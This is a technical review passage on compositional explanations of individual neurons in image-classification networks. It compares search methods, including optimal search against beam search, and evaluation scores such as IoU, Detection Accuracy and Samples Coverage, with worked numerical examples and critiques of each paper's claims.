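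The other test uses the formulas to change the network's predictions. The units come just before the network's final scoring step, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class. Mu and Andreas looked for units that contribute strongly to a class but whose formulas include an odd concept. They then edited photographs by hand to add or remove that concept, and called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples.

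A unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room", for instance, also matches ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit, which contributes to "swimming hole", matches water that isn't blue, and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". In other examples in the appendix, the prediction for a street changes to "fire escape" when the image contains a cradle, and the prediction for a forest path changes to "viaduct" when the image contains washing machines.

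This is better evidence for the formulas than any IoU, because each formula led to a correct prediction about an image that the search had never scored. The appendix reports tests with the pasted object at different sizes and positions. If the object is too small, the network usually keeps the original class. Pasting in the igloo changes the class quite reliably, and pasting in the cradle does so less reliably.

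But these are selected examples, and another reviewer complained that the paper offers no such measurements on a large scale. It would be useful to know how many attempts failed, and whether pasting an unrelated object into the corridor would also have changed the prediction. The blue water also fooled several networks that Mu and Andreas had not explained, while the igloo only worked on the ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas think the water example reflects a bias in the training photographs. If so, it confirms that the formula describes something the networks rely on, but is weaker evidence about the role of that particular unit.

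### New operators and altered scores

AND, OR and NOT can't express where things are relative to each other. Harth (2022), in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, added three operators and tested them on the same layer of the same kind of network. "A WITH B" keeps A's mask only in images that also contain B. "A CLOSE TO B" keeps the part of A's mask within two cells of B on the unit's 7 by 7 grid. EXPAND widens a concept's mask to neighbouring cells, since some units also fire just outside an object. To keep the computation manageable, Harth shrank the concept masks to the unit's grid instead of enlarging the grid.

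Harth also replaced the score. With the ordinary operators and IoU, more than half of the concepts in the length-3 formulas were scene labels, which cover whole images, although the units fired on small parts of them. His alternative subtracts some of the overlap that would occur by chance within each image. If the unit is active on *n* of an image's 49 cells and the formula covers *m* of them, random placement would give an overlap of *nm*/49 cells. The score is

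$$\mathrm{ImRoU} = \frac{\sum_{\text{images}} \left( \text{overlap} - 0.75 \cdot \frac{nm}{49} \right)}{\text{union}}$$

and Harth divides it by the highest value that the unit could reach. Suppose a unit is active on five cells of one image. A scene label overlaps all five, but chance would give five as well, so it contributes 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 to the numerator. An object label that covers seven cells, including those five, contributes about 4.5. With the ordinary operators, the new score increased the number of formulas without any scene labels from 52 to 331 of the 512. The factor of 0.75 is a judgement call. A factor of 1 would give every scene label a score of zero, which Harth considered too harsh.

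The new operators improved the results on both IoU and the altered score. Some of this is again expected, because extra operators enlarge the set of formulas, as extra length does, and EXPAND doesn't count towards the length. Harth himself calls the accuracy poor. If the formula and the unit cover equally many cells, an IoU of 0.1 means that the unit is inactive in over 80% of the cells the formula marks as active.

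To find out what the formulas were missing, Harth asked two people to study four units and then draw where each would fire on 60 new images. The two people scored higher than the formulas on all four units, by about a quarter on average. One described a unit as responding to "the area where you can sit and reach a table", which no formula over these labels could express. The study is very small, but it suggests that the low scores are partly due to the available labels and operators, not only to noise in the units. The choice of images also has a large effect on the scores. Harth used only images on which the unit fired, and rerunning the search on those raised the formulas' mean score from 0.089 to 0.158.

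Massidda and Bacciu (2023), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, added broader concepts instead of new operators. They linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "cat" comes under "feline" and "feline" under "animal". A pixel labelled "cat" then also counts as "animal", which increased the number of concepts from 672 to 1,177. Logically, "animal" is an OR of all the animals in the dataset, but it counts as a single concept and its parts are certain to belong together. The method avoids formulas like "slum OR toilet OR pantry", but it would also miss the vertical rails, since a cradle and a fire escape share no useful category.

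They report IoU together with the share of a concept's labelled pixels on which the unit is active, and they keep every concept above a cut-off, not just the best one. They prefer the pixel share for polysemantic units, because IoU counts the unit's activity on one concept as an error for all the others. For one unit of a ResNet-18, "house" had the highest IoU, at 0.098, followed by "shelter" and "building". "Bandstand" had the highest pixel share, at 0.631, followed by "pavilion" and "shed".

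Massidda and Bacciu note that the second list is more specialised. This is because, when the masks of the narrower concepts don't overlap, a broad concept's share is a weighted average of their shares, so "animal" can never score higher than the highest-scoring kind of animal. Ranking by this share therefore tends to put the broader concepts that Massidda and Bacciu added below the narrower ones.

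## How often the search misses the best formula

Measuring how often beam search misses the best formula requires knowing that formula, and until recently no method could find it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, which La Rosa and Gilpin posted in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, presents the first search guaranteed to find it.

### Why nobody scored every formula

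The 1,198 concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin take from Broden can be combined with the operators AND, OR and AND NOT into about 15 billion formulas of length 3. In their tests, an ordinary beam search scored 53,775 formulas for one unit in 5,929 seconds, or about 0.11 seconds per formula. At that speed, scoring all 15 billion would take about 54 years for a single unit, which is too long to be practical. La Rosa and Gilpin's slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, give 400 million hours, or about 45,000 years, but the paper's run times don't support so large a figure.

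Scoring is slow because the computer has to combine the concept masks pixel by pixel over the whole dataset. The new search avoids most of this work by calculating limits on a formula's IoU from counts it already has for single concepts.

### Limits on the score of a formula

The method sorts the labelled pixels in two ways. A pixel is either active or inactive, and it carries either exactly one label or several. Let *N* be the number of active pixels. For a given formula, let *I* be the number of its pixels that are active and *E* the number that are inactive, with the subscripts 1 for pixels with one label and *m* for pixels with several. Then

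$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I_1 + I_m}{N + E_1 + E_m}$$

This is the ordinary IoU, because the union is the active pixels plus the formula's inactive pixels. The equation holds as long as no operator can add a pixel that has none of the formula's labels, which is why NOT is only used in AND NOT.

Two concepts can't share a pixel that has only one label, so for these pixels the count after joining two concepts is exact. OR adds the two counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the count of the first concept. For pixels with several labels, the counts for "dog" and "white" are only enough to calculate the smallest and largest possible number of pixels that are both.

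The slides work through the example "dog OR white" with a few pixels. The last column of this table applies the paper's rules for AND to the same counts.

| Pixels | Dog | White | Dog OR white | Dog AND white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, one label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inactive, one label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Active, several labels | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Inactive, several labels | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

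Suppose the unit is active on ten pixels. The IoU of "dog OR white" is between (1 + 2)/(10 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.21 and (1 + 4)/(10 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.38. The IoU of "dog AND white" is at most 2/10 = 0.20. If formulas could have only two concepts, the search could discard "dog AND white" without combining any masks.

With a third concept, "(dog AND white) OR grass" might still be the best formula. The search therefore also needs an upper limit that covers every longer formula built from the current one. For extensions by OR, it takes the active pixels the formula may already match and adds, for each image, the largest number that any further concept could contribute. This limit can be too high, because it allows a different concept for each image, while a real formula has to use the same concepts for all of them. But it is never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula by mistake.

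The search always continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit, and it discards every formula whose upper limit is below the best value guaranteed so far. It starts with rough limits computed from totals over the dataset, and calculates the tighter image-by-image limits only for formulas that reach the front of the queue. When the queue is empty, the best formula the search has scored is the best possible one.

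"Best" here means best among formulas that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time. At length 3, this restriction excludes very little, mainly formulas such as "A AND NOT (B AND C)".

### Run times

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, using three sets of labelled images. They allowed at most three concepts per formula and kept five formulas at each step of the beam searches. Two of the beam searches use estimates to avoid scoring most candidates. One relies on the new limits, and the other, MMESH, relies on a method that La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both return the same formulas as the ordinary beam search. The table gives the average time per unit in seconds, on one graphics card.

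| Images | Concepts | Optimal search | Beam search with new limits | Beam search with MMESH | Ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlap | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| ADE20K, extended | 847, no overlap | 91 | 12 | 38 | 450 |
| Broden | 1,198, frequent overlap | 5,768 | 123 | 102 | 5,929 |

When concepts don't overlap, every count is exact, and the optimal search had to score only one formula in full per unit. On Broden, it scored an average of 47 formulas in full per unit, after estimating limits for about 128 million formulas, less than 1% of all possible ones.

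In their conference summary, La Rosa and Gilpin correctly describe the optimal search's run time as comparable to that of "exhaustive beam search", but this ordinary beam search is slow. The two guided beam searches are about fifty times faster on Broden. At these speeds, explaining all 512 units of the layer would take 34 days with the optimal search and less than 18 hours with the new guided beam search. The optimal search also slows down considerably for units that match no concept well, because thousands of formulas then have similar limits and the search can discard few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running a beam search first and looking for the optimum only for units that reach an IoU of 0.04.

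### What the beam search missed

On Broden, the two searches often returned different formulas. The slides give results for four networks, including EfficientViT, a recent vision transformer. Each figure in this table is a share of all units tested, and the last three columns break the first down by kind of difference. Because of rounding, those three can add up to slightly more or less than the first.

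| Network | Formulas that differ | Other concepts, lower IoU | Same concepts, lower IoU | Same concepts, same IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 21.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet | 39% | 28.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 2.1% |

La Rosa and Gilpin's range of 10 to 40% counts all of these beam search results as suboptimal, but a formula with the same IoU as the optimum is also optimal by the search's only criterion. Excluding those ties, beam search missed a higher IoU for about 7% of the ResNet's units, 23% of AlexNet's, 28% of DenseNet's and 24% of EfficientViT's. These rates depend on the width of the beam. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step instead of five, so their search probably missed a higher IoU for somewhat fewer units. With the new limits, widening the beam from 5 to 20 formulas on ADE20K raised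 the time per unit only from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes.

The gains in IoU are small. For the ResNet, the mean rose from 0.073 to 0.077, and the first version of the paper reports increases from 0.045 to 0.047 for AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 for DenseNet. These means seem to cover only the units whose formulas differ. If the ResNet means covered the whole layer, the 9% of units that changed would have to gain 0.044 on average, but the largest gain among the nine units the paper lists is 0.013. If the means cover only the changed units, the average improvement over the whole ResNet layer is about 0.0004.

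The paper shows the first nine units in each of three networks where beam search's formula differs from the best one, and these 27 cases suggest why beam search fails. For unit 56 of the ResNet, the best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. Beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with 0.045. Tables and chairs appear in many kinds of room, so "table OR chair" probably scores too low on its own for beam search to keep it until "dining room" can be added. In 11 of the 27 cases, the best formula has this form, with two labels joined by OR and then followed by AND. The problem can't arise when labels don't overlap, because AND would leave an empty mask and AND NOT would remove nothing, so the only useful formulas are lists joined by OR.

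Some of the missed formulas would change a reader's idea of what the unit responds to. Beam search described unit 21 of AlexNet as "(road AND street) AND NOT white", with an IoU of 0.028, while the best formula is "(waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor", with 0.031. The first describes streets and the second indoor floors. Perhaps the unit responds to flat ground in general. Both scores are below the usual threshold of 0.04, so neither formula counts as a description of the unit. The best formulas for 10 of the other 26 units also fall below that threshold.

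A formula with a higher IoU isn't always more sensible. For unit 41 of the ResNet, beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU of 0.0691. Meat at least goes with a butcher's shop, and the gain of 0.0004 could easily come from a few unusual photographs of mountains. The second formula is guaranteed to be optimal only for these images and labels, and a slightly different set of photographs might well reverse such a close result.

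### Clauses that no image tests

When the two formulas have the same concepts and the same IoU, they can still imply different things about the unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The exclusion can be tested only on flowers, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels and no image in the dataset has both. A reader would nevertheless conclude that the unit responds to ball pits and flowers, except in dining rooms.

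The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" for the same unit. To see why the scores are equal, one can apply the exclusion to each part of the first formula separately:

$$(B \lor F) \land \lnot D = (B \land \lnot D) \lor (F \land \lnot D)$$

No ball pit is in a dining room, so *B* AND NOT *D* covers the same pixels as *B* alone in every image.

La Rosa and Gilpin treat the second formula as the correct one and describe part of the first as "unverified". The second does summarize the evidence better, because it applies the exclusion only to flowers, where there are images to test it. But it also implies that a ball pit in a dining room would activate the unit, and no image shows that either. The IoU can't be used to choose between them. The optimal search rewrites some formulas into equivalent ones with tighter limits, which is probably why it returned this version.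 Settling the question would require showing the network a ball pit in a dining room, much as Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a corridor.

Three of the 27 listed units have a similar ambiguity. One pair of formulas is "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent". The label "pasture" covers the whole photograph, so excluding "sky" removes the upper part of the picture. Excluding "sky" doesn't affect tents, because a pixel that shows a tent doesn't also show sky. Someone who read the first formula as a statement about whole images might conclude that the unit ignores tents under an open sky, but neither formula means that.

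### Search error in comparisons

If two methods use different searches, a difference between their scores may come from the search and not from the units or the kind of explanation. Comparisons between networks can also be affected. Beam search misses the best formula more often in DenseNet than in ResNet, so comparing their beam search scores puts DenseNet at a slight disadvantage. For averages over a layer, the error is probably below 0.001, much smaller than the rise of 0.040 that Mu and Andreas got from longer formulas. Missing the best formula matters when two methods differ by a few thousandths, or when a paper draws conclusions from the wording of one unit's formula.

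All of these error rates are for formulas of at most three concepts and a single late layer in each network. With a wider activation range, 33% of the formulas for 50 DenseNet units differed from the optimum, so the problem isn't specific to the top 0.5% of activations. Nobody has measured the error rate for the length-10 formulas of Mu and Andreas. It could be higher or lower, because ten steps give beam search more chances both to drop a good formula and to make up for an early mistake. The optimal search is unlikely to provide a measurement soon, because its upper limits on a formula's score become looser with every concept that the formula may still add.

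When several formulas score almost the same for a unit, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning every formula whose score is within a set distance of the best. People would have more to read for each unit, but they would see when the choice between "meat" and "pink AND mountain" depends on the fourth decimal place of the score.

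## Detection Accuracy: a second metric to judge the formulas

Even an optimal search only finds the formula with the highest IoU, so it can't show whether IoU is a good way to judge formulas. In 2021, Makinwa and colleagues proposed an alternative, Detection Accuracy, which measures how consistently a unit responds to its explanation from one image to the next. They object to using the same score to both generate and judge explanations. They also cite work on what people want from explanations, which suggests that explanations should be selective and precise, whereas IoU favours longer formulas.

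### Counting images instead of pixels

For every image that contains the explanation, one checks whether the unit's active area touches the labelled area. A single shared pixel is enough. The score is the share of these images in which the two areas touch. In the notation used for IoU,

$$\mathrm{DetAcc}_{\text{image}} = \frac{\text{number of images with } |M(x) \cap L(x)| > 0}{\text{number of images with } |L(x)| > 0}$$

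Suppose the toy unit's 1,000 tennis court pixels lie in 20 images, and the unit is active somewhere on the court in 12 of them. "Tennis court" then has a Detection Accuracy of 12/20, or 0.60. The 1,000 baseball field pixels lie in 20 other images, and the unit is active somewhere on the field in nine of them, so "baseball field" scores 0.45. "Tennis court OR baseball field" covers all 40 images and scores 21/40, or 0.525. Adding "baseball field" to "tennis court" therefore raises the IoU from 0.154 to 0.163 but lowers Detection Accuracy from 0.60 to 0.525, so the two metrics rank these explanations in opposite order.

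The activation threshold limits the IoU of large concepts. Detection Accuracy avoids this limit by counting images, because a unit can overlap a large label in every image while covering little of it. The unit that fires only on the bedside lamp in each bedroom photograph has an IoU of 0.02 with "bedroom" but a Detection Accuracy of 1.

However, the score does not count the unit's activations outside the explanation. If the same unit also fired on a lamp in every kitchen and hotel lobby, "bedroom" would still score 1. In Gale and colleagues' terms, Detection Accuracy measures the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. The name "accuracy" is misleading, since a unit that fired somewhere in every photograph would get a perfect score with every scene label.

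### Single concepts against formulas

Makinwa and colleagues used both scores to compare single concepts with length-3 formulas on the last-layer units of four networks trained on Places365. The table gives the share of units for which each kind of explanation scored higher. The percentages don't always add up to 100 because the two kinds of explanation tied on some units.

| Network | Units | Higher IoU: single concept | Higher IoU: formula | Higher Detection Accuracy: single concept | Higher Detection Accuracy: formula |
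|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 56.45% | 43.16% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 0% | 100% | 37.89% | 60.94% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 53.76% | 45.31% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 56.46% | 42.82% |

They also extended the formulas for ResNet-18 to ten concepts. As the formulas got longer, average IoU generally rose and average Detection Accuracy generally fell. Makinwa and colleagues call the new evaluation more balanced, and argue that when a longer formula does score higher, the score reflects its value, not its length.

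A nearly even split is weak evidence for that, because tossing a coin for each unit would also produce one. It would be stronger evidence if the formulas scored higher on the units they describe better, but the experiment has no independent judgement of which units those are. The results for AlexNet also complicate the idea that Detection Accuracy generally favours short explanations, since the formula scored higher for 61% of its units.

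### Lists of concepts that never share an image

The toy unit's 0.525 lies exactly halfway between 0.60 and 0.45. This is because the two concepts appear in equally many images and never in the same one. In general, suppose that concept *A* appears in *n<sub>A</sub>* images and the unit touches it in *h<sub>A</sub>* of them, and likewise for *B*. If no image contains both, the score of "*A* OR *B*" is

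$$\frac{h_A + h_B}{n_A + n_B} = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B} \cdot \frac{h_A}{n_A} + \frac{n_B}{n_A + n_B} \cdot \frac{h_B}{n_B}$$

This is an average of the two separate scores, weighted by the number of images. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the formula can't score higher than the better of its two concepts. The same holds for longer lists of concepts.

This situation is common because many of the concepts in length-3 formulas are scene labels, and a photograph normally has only one scene label. For Mu and Andreas's unit 7, replacing "vineyard" with "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" more than doubled the IoU. Under Detection Accuracy, the formula can't score higher than the best of the three scenes, even if the unit responds strongly to all of them. Makinwa and colleagues use the "bullring" unit to illustrate the problem of IoU rising with formula length, but the longer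 formula clearly describes that unit better, and a metric that ranked "bullring" higher would be wrong.

Formulas can still score higher than single concepts on many units, because each unit's single concept is chosen for having the highest IoU and may not have the highest Detection Accuracy. If the toy unit's highest-IoU concept had been "baseball field", adding "tennis court" would have raised the Detection Accuracy from 0.45 to 0.525. The result then depends on whether the added concepts score higher than the original one, which may account for much of the nearly even split.

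The averaging also means that length alone doesn't lower the score. If a unit detects each of ten scenes 60% of the time, a formula listing all ten scores 0.60, the same as any one of them. The score falls when the search adds concepts that the unit detects less consistently. Beam search starts from the concepts that match best, so later additions are probably weaker on average, which would explain why Detection Accuracy falls as formulas grow.

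The limit need not apply to concepts that appear in the same images. Suppose tennis courts and tennis nets appear in the same 20 images. The unit touches the court in 12 of them and the net in eight, including five where it misses the court. "Tennis court" scores 0.60 and "tennis net" scores 0.40, but the unit touches at least one of them in 17 of the 20 images, so "tennis court OR tennis net" scores 0.85. Each shared image counts only once in the denominator, and touching either object counts as a hit. When two concepts appear in exactly the same images, joining them by OR never scores lower than the better one alone.

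AND can raise the score by narrowing the set of images. If a unit responds to tables mostly in dining rooms, "table AND dining room" scores higher than "table", because tables in offices no longer count as misses. AND NOT helps less often. Removing the shadowed part of a tennis court leaves the image in the denominator if any of the court is in the light. The image can then change only from a hit to a miss, if the unit was active only in the shadow. So "AND NOT shadow", which raised the toy unit's IoU to 0.186, can raise its Detection Accuracy only if it removes the label entirely from images that the unit misses.

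The bias is therefore mainly against lists of alternatives that occur in different images. La Rosa and colleagues report that OR connects most of the labels in their own length-3 formulas, so this bias matters a lot for their method. Such lists are also the natural way to describe a polysemantic unit.

### Correlation with the network's accuracy

To test whether the new score is informative, Makinwa and colleagues compared it with the network's classification accuracy. For each unit of the ResNet-18, they took the images on which the unit fires and the images that match its explanation, then measured accuracy on the union and on the intersection of these two sets. Finally, they calculated how strongly each accuracy correlated with the explanations' scores across units.

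For length-3 formulas, the correlation on the intersection was 0.49 with Detection Accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. On the union, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.27, respectively. The gap on the intersection was larger for single concepts, at 0.58 with Detection Accuracy and 0.04 with IoU. As formulas grew to ten concepts, the correlation generally fell for Detection Accuracy and rose for IoU. Makinwa and colleagues conclude that Detection Accuracy better reflects how the concepts in an image contribute to correct predictions, and that the extra concepts in long formulas are less important to the network.

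I don't think this is a valid test of an explanation.

Detection Accuracy is not directly connected to the quality of an explanation. An input-based explanation only has to describe what activates a unit, and a unit can respond consistently to something that leads the network to the wrong answer. A correct description of that unit would go with low accuracy. La Rosa and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2021 paper, later listed the correlation between IoU and accuracy among their additional statistics, noting that it is "not directly connected to the quality of the returned explanations".

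A correlation across units also doesn't show which of two explanations of the same unit is better. If every formula's Detection Accuracy were 0.2 lower, the formulas' correlations would be unchanged, but single concepts would score higher than formulas on many more units.

The high correlation on the intersection may have a simpler cause. A unit overlaps a scene label whenever it fires anywhere in the image, so for these labels the intersection is exactly the set of images that Detection Accuracy counts as hits. The network's task is to name the scene, and a visually distinctive scene, such as a bowling alley, might be easy to classify and also activate a unit in nearly every photograph of it. Detection Accuracy and the network's accuracy would then both be high because the scene is distinctive, whether or not "bowling alley" described the unit well.

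### Detection Accuracy inside the search

Makinwa and colleagues also tried two ways of using Detection Accuracy to generate explanations. In the first, beam search still kept the formulas with the highest IoU at each length, but the method selected the one among them with the highest Detection Accuracy and stopped when this score no longer improved. In the second, the method selected the formula by IoU as usual and used Detection Accuracy only to determine when to stop. The table compares the correlations with the network's accuracy for ResNet-18.

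| Explanations | Detection Accuracy, union | Detection Accuracy, intersection | IoU, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Formulas of length 3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Selected by Detection Accuracy | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Stopped by Detection Accuracy | 0.34 | 0.53 | −0.05 |

Selecting by Detection Accuracy gave 438 of the 512 units a one-concept explanation, and all the correlations fell. Short explanations are expected with averaging, because once the search has picked the highest-scoring concept, joining it to concepts from other images can't improve the score.

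Length doesn't explain the lower correlations, though, because Network Dissection's single concepts have the highest correlations with Detection Accuracy in the table. The problem may be rare concepts. A concept that appears in only five images, the minimum in this study, scores a perfect 1 if the unit's activation overlaps it in all five. A common concept is much less likely to reach that score, so choosing the highest-scoring concept would favour rare ones. Requiring a high IoU first limits this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

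Using the score only to stop the search produced formulas of more varied length, with a single concept for 245 units. Compared with the length-3 formulas, the correlations with Detection Accuracy rose, while those with IoU fell (from 0.27 to 0.20 on the union). Makinwa and colleagues take the fall as further evidence that IoU favours long explanations. This is plausible because when formulas differ in length, some of the difference in IoU between units is due to length alone.

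With 512 units, a correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the rise of 0.01 on the union is negligible. Single concepts still do better than the stopped search on both sets of images. If these correlations measured the quality of explanations, the best choice would be to go back to Network Dissection. The stopped search may have improved on the length-3 formulas simply because it returned a single concept for nearly half of the units.

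Makinwa and colleagues inspected the 245 units with a single concept and judged that for 179 of them, the concept summed up what the longer formula described. They call these "new specialized units". For the other 66, a longer formula had not improved the score.

The toy unit shows why a single-concept explanation is poor evidence of specialisation. The search starts with "tennis court", and IoU then favours adding "baseball field". Because this addition lowers Detection Accuracy from 0.60 to 0.525, the search stops and returns only "tennis court", although the unit also responds to nearly half of the baseball fields. If "baseball field" had come first, adding "tennis court" would have raised the score, and the search would have kept both. The explanation of a unit that responds to horses and dogs could omit one of them in the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues call an explanation too specific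 if it names only one of a unit's several concepts.

In their conclusion, Makinwa and colleagues consider Detection Accuracy more valuable for evaluating explanations than for generating them. They suggest letting the search continue after a small drop in the score. A tolerance of 0.1 would be enough to keep "baseball field" for the toy unit, but researchers would have to choose the tolerance, and the stopping rule was partly meant to avoid choosing a maximum length.

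### Two formulas with the same name

In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues included Detection Accuracy in a set of scores for compositional explanations and cited the 2021 paper for it. But their formula adds up pixels:

$$\mathrm{DetAcc}_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |L(x)|}$$

For the toy unit, "tennis court" scores 0.20 by this formula and 0.60 by counting images. The 2023 paper also includes the image count, but calls it Samples Coverage and presents it as a new metric. The confusion may come from the notation in the 2021 paper, where the score is a ratio of two sums over masks and only the text explains that the sums count images.

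The definition can change which explanation scores highest. La Rosa and colleagues report both scores for single concepts and length-3 formulas, averaged over units. The networks in the first four rows were trained on Places365, and every row except the first uses 50 randomly chosen units.

| Network and images | Image form: single concept | Image form: formula | Pixel form: single concept | Pixel form: formula |
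|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ADE20K | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, ADE20K | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| DenseNet-161, ADE20K | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, Pascal | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

For ResNet-18 on ADE20K, single concepts do better in the image form and formulas in the pixel form. La Rosa and colleagues note that most of the single concepts there are scene labels. A unit overlaps a scene label wherever it fires in the photograph, but it is active on only a small part of the label's pixels, so these labels score well when counting images and badly when counting pixels. This reversal mostly doesn't recur in the other rows. Single concepts have the higher average in the image form in all six rows, while the differences in the pixel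 form are small and vary in direction.

The AlexNet averages are hard to reconcile with the 2021 result, in which formulas had the higher image score for 61% of units. Both can be right only if formulas score much lower than single concepts for the remaining units, or if the 50 units in the later sample are unusual.

The pixel form is also a less independent check on IoU. Together with Activation Coverage, it determines IoU exactly, so a search that maximises IoU already uses the same counts. It has the averaging problem too. Joining labels that don't overlap with OR gives the average of their scores, weighted by their pixels, which can't exceed the highest separate score. "Tennis court OR baseball field" scores 350/2,000, or 0.175, between the separate scores of 0.20 and 0.15. A joined label can score higher than both its parts only if they share pixels, not just images, and the unit is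 less active on the shared pixels than on the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues call the same ratio "precision", and it failed one of their two checks on metrics.

The double meaning persists in more recent work. La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 paper on open-vocabulary explanations again cites the 2021 paper for Detection Accuracy, but its appendix defines the metric by pixels and lists the image count as Samples Coverage. A reader who follows the citation to interpret a reported value of 0.14 will find the definition of a different quantity.

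## Several activation ranges and a set of scores

Detection Accuracy, like IoU, depends on which activation values count as active, and nearly all the results so far count only the top 0.5% as active. La Rosa and colleagues argued in 2023 that this range gives only a partial view of a unit. A layer might look uninterpretable at its highest activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, finds a separate formula for each of several activation ranges.

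They also tested whether a network uses its lower activations, by masking one range at a time and counting the predictions that changed. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking one of their five ranges changed between 9.7% (the lowest range) and 13.8% (the highest), so the lower activations clearly have some effect. But the highest range includes the top 0.5% and more, and masking all of it changed less than one additional percentage point of predictions. If researchers can study only one range, the top 0.5% still seems a sensible choice.

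### Five ranges and a faster search

For each unit, the method collects all non-zero activations over the probing dataset and uses k-means clustering to sort them into five groups of similar value. The lowest and highest values in each group are the limits of one activation range. Range 1 has the weakest activations and range 5 the strongest. A pixel counts as active for a range only if its value lies between the limits, so the strongest pixels are inactive for range 3. Beam search then finds a formula of up to three concepts for each range by maximising IoU.

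La Rosa and colleagues preferred clustering to fixed percentiles because a fixed split could divide a unit's activations on cars among several ranges, and the search might then miss "car". K-means makes this less likely but can't rule it out, since it uses only the activation values. The choice of five ranges also affects the scores. La Rosa and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.15 with five, 0.09 with ten and 0.07 with fifteen. With more ranges, many labels were repeated and fewer than about 30% were new.

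An ordinary beam search took over an hour for one range of one unit, so five ranges would have been impractical. The shortcut, MMESH, stores the smallest rectangle around each concept's mask in each image (the bounding box) and the largest rectangle that fits inside the mask. Two masks must overlap by at least as much as their inner rectangles do, and at most as much as their bounding boxes do. Suppose a car covers 400 pixels of an image, a tree covers 300, and their bounding boxes share 50. "Car OR tree" must then cover at least 650 pixels, and it can't contain more active pixels than the car and the tree added together. MMESH uses such limits to calculate an estimate that is never below the formula's true IoU, so the search can safely discard any formula whose estimate is below the best score found so far. In a test on 100 units, this reduced the formulas scored in full from 39,656 to 129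 per unit, and the time to under two minutes. A version without the rectangles still had to score 5,990.

### The six scores

La Rosa and colleagues want researchers to report six scores together. The table shows these scores for the toy unit and "tennis court", assuming the unit is active in 24 images in total.

| Score | What it measures | Toy unit |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Pixels both active and labelled, as a share of those that are either | 200/1,300 = 0.154 |
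| Detection Accuracy, pixel form | Share of labelled pixels that are active | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| Samples Coverage | Share of images with the label in which the active area touches it | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Activation Coverage | Share of active pixels that carry the label | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| Explanation Coverage | Share of images with any activity in which the active area touches the label | 12/24 = 0.50 |
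| Label Masking | Similarity of the unit's activations before and after hiding everything except the label | Requires running the network |

Samples Coverage is the image form of Detection Accuracy under another name.

Activation Coverage and Explanation Coverage both measure how much of the unit's activity the label accounts for, but they can differ widely. Suppose 412 of the 500 active pixels were on courts in 12 images, and the other 88 were stray pixels in 88 different images. Activation Coverage would be 0.82 and Explanation Coverage only 0.12, because Explanation Coverage counts an image with one stray pixel as much as an image with a whole court.

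La Rosa and colleagues' formula for Explanation Coverage divides by the number of images in which the unit is active, so a value near one means that the label is present when the unit fires. They describe the converse, writing that a value near one means that the unit fires when the image includes the label. A unit that fired on a tenth of the images that include a court, and on no other images, would have an Explanation Coverage of 1 and a Samples Coverage of 0.1.

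Label Masking is the only one of the six scores that requires changing the images. It can show that a unit depends on something outside its label. If a unit fires on airplanes only against the sky, the active pixels may match "airplane" well, but hiding the sky would change the activations. The score is the cosine similarity between the activations in the selected range before and after masking, averaged over the images in which the unit is active.

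Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the values, which is a serious weakness here. If two active pixels drop from 4 and 3 to 0.4 and 0.3, the score is still 1, although the unit has lost 90% of its activation. The published values are also surprisingly high. For single concepts in a ResNet-18, mean Label Masking is 0.62, while mean Explanation Coverage is only 0.14. Even if every image in which the active area overlaps the label scored 1, the others would have to average about 0.56 for the mean to reach 0.62. Either images without overlap score well, or the calculation used fewer images than the formula implies. La Rosa and colleagues list a version that keeps the size of the change, but they found its values hard to compare between units.

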